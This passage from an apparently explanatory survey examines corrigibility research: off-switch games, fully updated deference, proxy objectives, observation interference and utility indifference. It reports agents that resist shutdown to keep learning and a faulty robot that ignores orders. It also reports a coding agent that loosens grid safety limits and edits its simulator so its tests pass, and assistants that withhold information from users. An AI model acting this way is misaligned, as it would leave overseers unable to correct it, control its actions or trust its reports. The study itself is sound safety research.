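Here C is a correction, in which she overrules the robot's best guess by stopping an action it expects to be good or allowing one it expects to be bad. The term |μ|Pr(C) is the average loss in utility from corrections if they were unrelated to the action's worth. The slope π′ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action when it is worth slightly more, so E[π′(U)] is large if her decisions follow U closely. The formula multiplies E[π′(U)] by the variance because her judgement is more useful to a robot that knows less. The proof uses the fact that, for a normal distribution, E[Uπ(U)] equals μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)].

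The same formula works for other patterns of error. Suppose a robot's belief about the value of an action has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the human is perfectly rational, Δ is 0.70 − 0.31, or about 0.40, so the robot waits. If the human misjudges the action's value by a random error with a standard deviation of 4, Δ is 0.35 − 0.41, or about −0.06, so the robot acts.

Sometimes an agent shouldn't defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with how well the car is driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

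### Deferring and listening

The threshold can be very low in cases that look ordinary. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant program decides whether to book a hotel. Given the program's information, the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so there is a 90% chance that she would like it. The expected value is 40 for booking without asking and 40.5 for deferring to a reliable user. But her answer might mislead the program because the line is noisy, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. If that happens more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better.

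This is consistent with the well-known theorem that free information never makes a rational agent expect to do worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to that theorem, but Neth points out that deferring differs from learning. An agent that learns something can still choose any action afterwards, whereas an agent that defers has to do what it is told. If the user's answer misleads 2% of the time, deferring is worth 39.68, while listening and then choosing freely is worth 40, because the program will book the hotel whatever she says. The program therefore has no reason to avoid hearing her answer or to act on it.

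Neth's more serious point is that when answers can mislead the agent, whether it defers to people depends on its *prior*, the belief it starts with. Uncertainty was appealing because the agent would defer even if designers hadn't specified people's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get that right instead, which is presumably about as hard as getting a reward function right.

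Neth also questions whether an agent would value information at all. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can recommend refusing free information. Ordinary expected-utility reasoning can too if the agent thinks it might update its beliefs incorrectly, and exact updating takes too much computation for most realistic problems. An agent that updates fairly well will still usually gain by listening, so this weakens the guarantee that agents accept correction more than the general tendency to do so. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible.

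### The price of extra doubt

A designer could try to make a robot more willing to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy estimate of the customer's utility. When they made the robot treat the estimate as noisier than it was, it had more incentive to wait but was less useful. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

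Ignoring evidence loses more when the robot has many options. Suppose one of ten actions is worth +10 and the rest are worth −20, and the robot's evidence identifies the good one 70% of the time. If a rational human vetoes every bad proposal, a robot that proposes the action its evidence favors scores 7 on average. A robot built to ignore the evidence proposes an action at random and scores 1 on average, though it would score 5 if there were only two actions, one of them good. The veto prevents the extra doubt from doing direct harm, but the human gets little benefit from owning the robot.

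Asking also takes time and attention, which the original game leaves out. The robot should ask only if asking lowers utility by less than 6 in the example with values of +10 and −20, and by less than 0.5 in the hotel example. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. Nobody would want such a robot, and the best one would sometimes act without asking, while still stopping when told to. The paper suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

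Freedman and Gleave also extend the game to many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the human switches the robot off after its first proposal. The robot learns that this action was bad, but it could use the other 99 rounds to find a better one, so it prefers to stay on. They fix this by letting the human reply "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she still chooses "off", a robot that trusts her judgement can infer that none of its other actions is worth trying. The fix relies on her judging whole plans correctly, which gets harder as plans get longer. Asking about one small step at a time makes each judgement easier, but she has to answer many more questions.

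### A human who sees less than the agent

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, as well as her own preferences. A capable agent will often know things she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that such an agent may have a reason not to wait for her decision, even if she is perfectly rational and they share the same payoff.

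In the paper's main example, an agent has code meant to delete files from a user's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code is either legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The user sees only the operating system version, and the agent sees only the type of code. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0.

| Version | Legacy code runs | Modern code runs |
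|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its waiting. She stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, so the expected payoff is 1. In the best joint plan, the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user still allows code only on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75 because she can infer from the agent's waiting that the code is modern.

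This incentive would disappear if the agent could tell her which type of code it has. She could then block both bad combinations, for a payoff of 2, and the agent could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent loses nothing by always waiting for a rational human who has all its information, and that it never needs to wait if it has all of hers.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent wait less. A variant of the game has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

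| Version | Type A runs | Type B runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the agent to always wait and for her to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the full version number, she can also allow type B on version 1.1, provided she knows it is type B. The agent can convey this by running type A unasked and waiting only with type B. This raises the expected payoff to 4/3 but leaves her no control over type A. Garber and colleagues also found cases where letting the agent send more messages makes it wait less, so improving communication a little doesn't reliably increase deference.

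In each of these games, the user is better off on average when the agent sometimes acts alone. But this depends on both players having the same payoff and the right probabilities. If the agent is wrong about what type A code does and follows the plan that gives 4/3, the user has no chance to stop it. A designer who worries about such errors could rank deference strictly above task reward. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this and proves exact corrigibility in a single round of the partially observable game. However, this deference can lower the payoff. In the first file-deletion game, if the players can't send messages, an agent that always waits can get at most 1 instead of 1.75.

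An agent that decides for itself whether to shut down might still do so when it should. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down whenever an attentive human would ask it to. Among other things, the agent must know what the human has observed, and she must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown.

The results are harder to predict with more than one agent. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that each accept correction alone still do so together. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two agents that can each act or ask a human to choose for them. Whether both ask depends on how uncertain they are and how rational they think the human is. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, an agent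 is in some cases more willing to ask a less rational human.

### An agent that has learned all it can

In the original game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might prefer to avoid being switched off, learn from that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such a source as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a human who is rational enough.

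In the earlier example, where the action is worth +10 or −20, waiting is worth 5.7 if the human errs 10% of the time. If the robot can learn U itself, and doing so lowers its score by 0.5, then learning U and deciding alone is worth 6.5. Once it knows that U is 10, waiting can only lower its score, because the human can change the outcome only by mistakenly vetoing the action.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of assistance games as a route to corrigibility, calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that prompted an exchange between him and Russell, explains it with a toy example. An AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, but its programmer reaches for the off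 switch, so it rules that theory out. If it guesses between the other two, it will be right half the time. It should therefore let her switch it off if people, left to themselves, would achieve more than half of what is possible under the true theory. With a hundred equally likely theories that have nothing in common, they would need to achieve only 1%.

The argument that plenty of uncertainty makes an agent easy to switch off omits one of the AI's options, which is to stay on, find out which theory is true and then pursue the goal it describes. For shutdown to be the better choice, the human alternative has to beat what a well-informed AI could achieve. Yudkowsky adds that the AI can foresee that it will learn more, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

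Russell replied that staying on to observe is also an action, and it may do harm the AI doesn't know about, such as using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is certain that staying on is harmless, it should announce its intention and let people decide. This works as long as the AI expects to learn something about the harm from people's decisions that it couldn't learn as well by itself. Otherwise, the original problem comes back.

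Another reply is that deference *should* fade as the agent learns. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that gets a series of orders from a human who sometimes orders the wrong thing (*Should Robots be Obedient?*). The robot estimates her preferences from the orders and does what it expects to be best for her. They prove that, on average, this robot never does worse than one that always obeys, and that it does better unless she is perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The less reliable she is, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, although it learns more slowly from her.

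If the robot's model is right, the human is better off with a robot that ignores her mistakes than with one that always defers to her, unless she values having the final say for its own sake. But the proof assumes the model is right, and people want an off switch largely in case it is wrong.

### When the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a small programming error can make a robot ignore human instructions. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 when θ is 0 and −50 when θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the robot's formula to 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human tells it to do.

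In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game's expected value is negative however well she plays. Letting her order a shutdown before the harm occurs doesn't help, because the faulty robot is certain that continuing is worth more than 0 and ignores the order. More evidence about θ doesn't help either, because the robot could have θ exactly right and still be wrong about what it implies for her.

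The human does better if the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. She can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it doesn't. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so with a 10% chance of a fault the average is 0.9. Carey shows that this gain disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which it must obey. Designers would then also need to change the objective so that the robot has no reason to avoid them.

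The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's belief about the human's utility is correct, so it doesn't cover Carey's robot. He argues that an agent that was corrigible only because it was uncertain would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no real system could compute this. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior or the reward function contains serious errors.

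Milli and colleagues found a similar effect when their robot's model lacked some features the human cared about. The robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. This makes sense because an order that no preference in the model can explain looks like a mistake. When the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

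They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its model can explain them. If it often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were. But the test relies on the rest of the robot's model being correct. Carey describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. Each time the human orders the good action, the robot's prediction seems correct, so it passes the test and then repeatedly carries out the bad action.

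In the 2022 exchange, Russell's main answer to Yudkowsky was that a well-designed prior would prevent this sort of failure. An AI that initially gives the true utility function some probability, and updates correctly, shouldn't become certain of a false one. In his view, the paperclip example works only because its prior gives zero probability to everything people really want. Yudkowsky answered that an agent can stop learning while still uncertain. It stops when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, and then acts on the probability-weighted average of the utility functions it still considers possible.

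The formula for Δ supports Yudkowsky on this point. It multiplies the variance of the robot's belief by the slope of the human's response, so the robot has no reason to wait if her decisions can't help resolve its uncertainty. An agent therefore needs more than a prior that preserves some uncertainty in order to defer. It must also expect people to know something relevant that it doesn't, and to act on that knowledge.

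Russell also argued that a small error in the prior would do little damage. If the AI maximised a utility function only 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible utility, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. The 99.9% figure follows if "0.1% different" describes the value of the outcomes, but not if it describes how the function is written. In Carey's example, when θ is 1, a single wrong sign leads to a loss of 50 instead of a gain of 1. Yudkowsky thinks that any learning rule people now know how to state would settle on a utility function far from what they value, and that maximising it would destroy everything they care about.

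The blog post does not take a side, but suggests that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that can't be corrected. If this can't happen, Russell's argument works, and an agent that stops deferring does so because it has learned what people want. If it can, the agent will ignore the off switch when people most need it, and they will have to rely on a shutdown mechanism that works whatever the agent believes about them.

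## What if the principal's utility is misjudged, or there is no single one?

An agent with a wrong model of its principal's utility may ignore her corrections, but it can also harm her before she notices anything to correct. The easiest mistake for a designer is to leave out something the principal cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a principal who can't list everything she cares about. In their model, the world has several attributes, and her utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. She gives the robot a *proxy objective* that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

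Suppose a robot gardener has 10 litres of water a day for a vegetable bed and a flower bed. If the vegetables get x litres and the flowers get y, the garden is worth √x + √y to its owner. Each bed now gets 4 litres and 2 litres go unused, so the garden is worth 4. Vegetables are easy to weigh, so the owner scores the robot on x alone. If the robot gives the vegetables the unused water first, the garden changes as follows.

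| Vegetables (robot's score) | Flowers | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The robot stops at the last row, where the owner is worse off than if she had never switched it on. The best possible split, 5 litres each, is worth 4.47 to her. If she checks early, she will see the score and her satisfaction rising together, but she can infer little from this about where the robot will stop.

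Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something the proxy includes, and raise its score. The owner's loss depends on how low the missing attribute can go. The gardener can't give the flowers less than zero water, so the owner loses at most 0.84 compared with the start. But if the garden were worth log x + log y, because she couldn't do without either bed, the starting point would be worth 2.77 and a split of 9.99 and 0.01 would be worth −2.30. As y approaches zero, her utility falls without limit.

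Their main theorem is that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the principal's utility below any given level if two conditions hold: a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or very bad for her, and an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are roughly enough to satisfy the first condition. The theorem holds whichever attributes she leaves out and however the robot optimises.

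Getting a weight wrong does much less damage than leaving an attribute out. If the owner scores the robot on 2√x + √y, it gives the vegetables 8 litres and the garden is worth 4.24. She would have to overrate the vegetables threefold before the robot stopped improving on the starting point. This supports Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features rather than too few.

### Two remedies and their combination

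One remedy is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The gardener then gives the unused 2 litres to the vegetables and stops at 4.45. Any gain in the proxy is now a real gain, but the robot has to know what it mustn't change, and the owner hasn't told it. Designers of penalties for side effects face the same problem.

The owner could instead change the proxy as the work goes on. This guarantees nothing if the robot can waste resources, since it might ruin the flowers for one extra drop on the vegetables. The owner's only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from one attribute only what it needs to improve another. The owner can then keep gaining by scoring the robot on whatever would currently benefit most from extra resources. When the split reaches 6 and 4 litres, she switches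 the score to the flowers, and she steps in again at 5 and 5. She must check often enough to keep up with the robot, and it must not prevent her from changing the score.

Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state, assuming diminishing returns. In each round, the owner scores the robot on the attribute most worth increasing and the one least worth keeping, and the robot holds the rest fixed. If three beds had 1, 4 and 7 litres of water, the robot would move 3 litres from the last bed to the first, leaving each with 4 litres after one round.

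### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

The owner might prefer to get the objective right the first time. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a lower bound on the information this would take. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy that the designer fixed in advance. The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

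They compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot acting at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot maximising an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance counts as catastrophic if its average value to the designer is below a threshold v, set somewhere between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

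D(v‖q)/p

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here q is the average value of maximising an arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation, and p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for. D measures how far apart v and q are:

D(v‖q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

The formula divides by p because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. She has to identify about 1/p good outcomes to be reasonably sure that the agent can reach one.

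With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, and if p is one in a billion, it needs half a gigabyte. Developers could easily supply either. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maintains a company's software, for which an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. But for D alone to reach a terabyte at v = 0.5, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The theorem is sound, but nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether the requirement is prohibitive.

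The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is plainly false of people. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of similar outcomes that all have the same value, and argue that this hardly helps. For their software example, they assume that an agent that can't reach one outcome in a cluster can't reach the others either. That seems too pessimistic, because an agent that can't produce one exact sequence of log files can usually produce a very similar one.

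Their informal example, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulator tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could close either loophole after seeing it, but couldn't have listed every such loophole beforehand.

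More hopefully, the paper also shows that some proxy does better than acting blindly, however little information the designer can supply, provided that the agent optimises the proxy only mildly and that the blind policies aren't all equally good. A gardener that stopped at 6 litres would do well even with an objective that ignores flowers. The theorem covers only objectives fixed in advance, so it leaves open what an agent could achieve by learning her preferences as it works.

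### Why behaviour doesn't reveal utility

An agent that learns preferences has to infer them from evidence, much of which is what people do. Suppose a principal picks coffee over tea on 90% of mornings. Under the exp(βQ) rule, where β is again her reliability, she chooses coffee with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is how much more coffee is worth to her. Her choices imply that βd is about 2.2. She might have d = 2.2 and β = 1, or d = 1 and β = 2.2. She might also have d = −2.2 and β = −1, which would mean that she prefers tea but usually picks coffee by mistake. Watching her for another year would give a more precise estimate of βd but wouldn't separate β from d.

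Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Her behaviour alone therefore does not determine her reward function, even for an observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Watching her in more environments does not solve this problem, though it can often fix an ordinary shortage of data.

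Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of the principal's behaviour, as scientists do with rival theories that fit the same data, leads to useless explanations. She might want nothing and just behave this way, she might want at every moment to do exactly what she is doing, or she might want the opposite and get everything wrong. Each of these explanations is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account has to add where she goes wrong and by how much. For instance, people who have just looked at an irrelevant number let it influence what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument that realistic accounts are more complex is informal, but a related result is easy to check. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description,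 so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

People still judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone, and hope that a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest. In the coffee example, if we assume only that she chooses better than chance, then β is positive and she prefers coffee, though we still don't know how strongly.

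Correcting for systematic errors requires an assumption about when people make them. Perhaps she has coffee on 90% of rushed mornings but only 40% of mornings when she has time to think. If thinking reduces mistakes, she slightly prefers tea and drinks coffee out of habit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends assumptions of this kind, based on *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A model built on this idea gives more weight to choices people have thought about longer, and treats their failed plans as evidence of what they were trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which human biases were efficient in the environment where people evolved. They thought it extremely hard to apply, and objected that people's goals differ from what evolution selected for.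 The assumption that thinking reduces mistakes can also fail in ordinary cases, since some people talk themselves out of things they enjoy. It still rules out far more explanations of her behavior than simplicity does, and an agent can test parts of it by asking her.

### An assistant that hides information

A principal who wants to correct a faulty objective needs to see what the agent is doing. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show that an assistant can have reasons to limit what she sees even when it has exactly the same objective as she does. They define *interference* as choosing an action that gives her less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

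Sometimes a shared objective leads to more openness. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, her expected payoff from the experiment is −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average payoff of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the user observes to get the best joint result.

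This changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose a user is choosing from a list of five versions of a program, and only the assistant knows that just one of them works with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. She picks the right version 20% of the time from the full list and every time if the assistant removes the other four. If she knows that it removes only incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the human takes the assistant's whole policy into account in this way, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. An assistant that can explain itself doesn't need to remove anything either, although the proof ignores the time she spends reading explanations.

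Another motive for interfering with what a user sees is to find out what she wants. For example, a user is about to choose between two general-purpose computers. The assistant will later have to choose between a general-purpose machine and a graphics machine for her, so it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. This is much harder to defend than shortening a list, because it gives her a false picture of her options. The motive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preference, but Emmons and colleagues note that asking before every decision would be tiresome.

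Human error can also give an assistant a reason to interfere. Suppose a user has to pick one of two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual tells her which is right and what it is worth, while a short summary tells her only which is right. If she picks each setting with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the setting's expected value and β = 1, she can expect 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual. Emmons and colleagues explain that the manual is complicated and easy to misread, but the formula doesn't represent its length. The summary does better because the modeled user makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and the manual tells her when the right setting is worth only 1. The example depends on this model of error, and real users might behave differently.

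They also simulated a user choosing among five products, with an assistant that knew something about two of them that she didn't. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, which amounts to choosing for her. Hiding products did more harm as she became more reliable, because it also wasted information that only she had.

These assistants all have the right objective, but a user who finds an entry missing can't tell whether her assistant removed it for a good reason or misjudged what she wants. If it misjudged, she might have picked the missing entry. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. For the list of versions, marking the incompatible ones would work as well as removing them.

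### Do people have utility functions at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that the principal has a utility function to find or serve. They describe a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in either country would settle the matter, but it may well not. A utility function can't represent her state of mind, because it has to give one option a higher number than the other or give both the same number. Experiments have found gaps like this in people's preferences.

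Preferences also change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct them from their values and their reasons for acting, and revise them as they learn, reflect or get used to what is available. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while interacting with AI systems. An objective that counts only satisfied preferences gives the same score to an assistant that respects what its principal wants and one that has led her to want something easier to provide. Russell criticizes recommender systems for changing users' preferences in this way.

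The classic defence of utility is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy four axioms, she acts as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One axiom is that she can compare any two prospects, which the emigrant can't do. Defenders reply that someone who violates this axiom is open to exploitation. Let A be staying, A− staying with slightly less money, and B moving. The emigrant prefers A to A− but can't rank B against either. She might therefore swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up with less money than if she had simply stayed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. So preferences with gaps needn't be irrational, though she has to keep track of her past choices.

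The practical defence of using a utility function is stronger. An agent must act even when its principal can't rank the options, and it will face choices she has never considered. A list of all her comparisons would be huge and wouldn't help with new cases, whereas a utility function is compact and applies to them automatically. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade time against comfort. Designers can also define utility over whole histories, so that it matters whether the principal kept a promise, or use a range of numbers where she is undecided. If she changes her mind because she has learned something, the agent can aim at what she would want if she were better informed.

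The framework has no good answer when a change in the principal's utility leaves her no better informed. An assistant might be able to encourage the emigrant either to go or to stay, and she might come to approve of whichever she did. Her utility after moving would favour moving, her utility after staying would favour staying, and her present utility doesn't settle the question. Somebody has to choose which of these utilities the assistant should maximise, because the rule of maximising expected utility doesn't specify one. The choice matters a great deal for an assistant that advises someone for years, though hardly at all for a program that books one flight.

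Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training general assistants to meet agreed standards for a good assistant. Such an assistant would help a person understand hard choices but leave them to her, and would refuse to harm others for her. Another suggestion is to have agents protect people's options instead of maximising their utility. The first proposal better describes what the emigrant's assistant should do. But designers would still have to learn the standards from human judgements, which can be incomplete or ambiguous in the same ways as evidence about preferences.

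### Several principals

When an agent works for a group, it has to combine preferences that conflict. The economist John Harsanyi proved that the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities if every member and the agent satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the members share the same beliefs, and the agent prefers one prospect to another whenever all the members do. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Choosing them requires a common scale for different people's utilities, as choosing α did in u_A + αu_P.

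Developers of language models usually pool the judgements of many raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by others showing that this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. They warn that pooling can fail a minority, for example when most raters don't notice a kind of abuse aimed at a few people.

People may also misreport what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several humans. The robot tries to maximise a combined measure such as the sum of their rewards, but each human cares only about their own. A principal could be frank in the original game because the robot served only her interests, but here she competes with the other principals for influence over it.

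Two flatmates, Anna and Ben, have a robot that runs the heating. Each sets the thermostat for a while to show what they like, and the robot then keeps the room at the average of their two settings. Anna likes 18 degrees and Ben likes 22, and each person's loss is the square of the difference between the room's temperature and their ideal. If both are honest, the robot chooses 20 degrees and each loses 4. But if Ben exaggerates and sets the thermostat to 26, the average is 22. Ben then loses nothing and Anna loses 16, so the total loss doubles from 8 to 16.

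Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a later paper with the same main title, show that the same trick works against a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. That method looks for a reward function whose best behaviour matches the average of all the demonstrations, so a strategic person gives a demonstration that pulls the average towards their own ideal. A computer can quickly find a demonstration that does this well. The researchers compare this to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extreme messages.

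A cleverer way of combining the demonstrations wouldn't remove the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if everyone always has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, the procedure must allow only two possible outcomes, let a single person decide, or be a random mixture of these two unattractive kinds.

The theorem assumes that people care only about the final decision, but Ben has to sit in the room while he demonstrates. If he gives this period a weight of w relative to the time when the robot is in charge, and Anna is honest, his best exaggeration is 4/(4w + 1) degrees. That is 4 degrees when w is 0 and 0.8 when w is 1. If both exaggerate and w is 1, they settle on 17 and 23 degrees. The robot then chooses 20, the same temperature it would have chosen if both had been honest, so they made the room less comfortable for themselves without changing the decision.

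Ben's exaggeration shrinks as w grows but never disappears, because a tiny lie has almost no downside for him. If the thermostat moves only in whole degrees and Anna is honest, he stops lying once w exceeds 1.75. Fickinger and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, and people give their own demonstrations more than M times the weight of the robot's behaviour, nobody gains by misreporting under any procedure. That condition is demanding, but smaller weights also help. In a vote with three voters and three options, where the most popular option wins, a voter could gain by misreporting with a third of all possible preferences. If each voter also receives, once, the option they vote for, that share falls to a ninth. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where abuse has consequences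 for the person who writes it.

Even honest demonstrations may not tell the robot enough when it has more than one principal, though with a single principal it only needs to know her favourite option. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, while each person's favourite totals 0.6. A robot that sees only what each person likes best will never pick the middle option.

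To learn more about people's preferences, the robot can carry out a person's choice only the first time that person makes it. People who prefer to get their rewards sooner then choose their options in order from best to worst, which reveals their whole ranking. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with M options, the highest possible total utility is at most a constant multiple of √(M log M) times what this method achieves on average. With a hundred options, √(M log M) is about 21, so the guarantee is loose. Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, which the robot would need to know to find the option with the highest total utility.

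## Can an objective be transformed so that the agent accepts its replacement?

A principal who can't yet state her utility, or a group that hasn't agreed on one, will probably give an agent a flawed objective and need to change it later. An agent with a fixed objective normally has a reason to prevent the change. It judges the change only by its current objective, u_A, and if it maximises something else tomorrow, tomorrow's choices will probably score worse by u_A. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that the agent has this reason even if it knows its programmers meant to give it a different objective. It then also has a reason to hide the mistake from them.

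Shutdown is the simplest case, since switching an agent off amounts to replacing its objective with "do nothing". Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent will try to keep its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed, and to get it pressed if it prefers what happens when it is. Thorstad cautions that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so it won't necessarily resist shutdown just because survival helps with one of them. But a designer who isn't sure what the objective contains can't rely on other goals to prevent resistance.

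Soares and colleagues reject penalising the agent for resisting when its objective is replaced, because it would still gain by resisting and would look for ways to resist that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want an agent with no reason to resist, unlike one that defers only while it is uncertain what people want.

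### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator. A capable AI would take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's utility function so that it values being blown up exactly as much as carrying on. Designers could do this without understanding the rest of the function.

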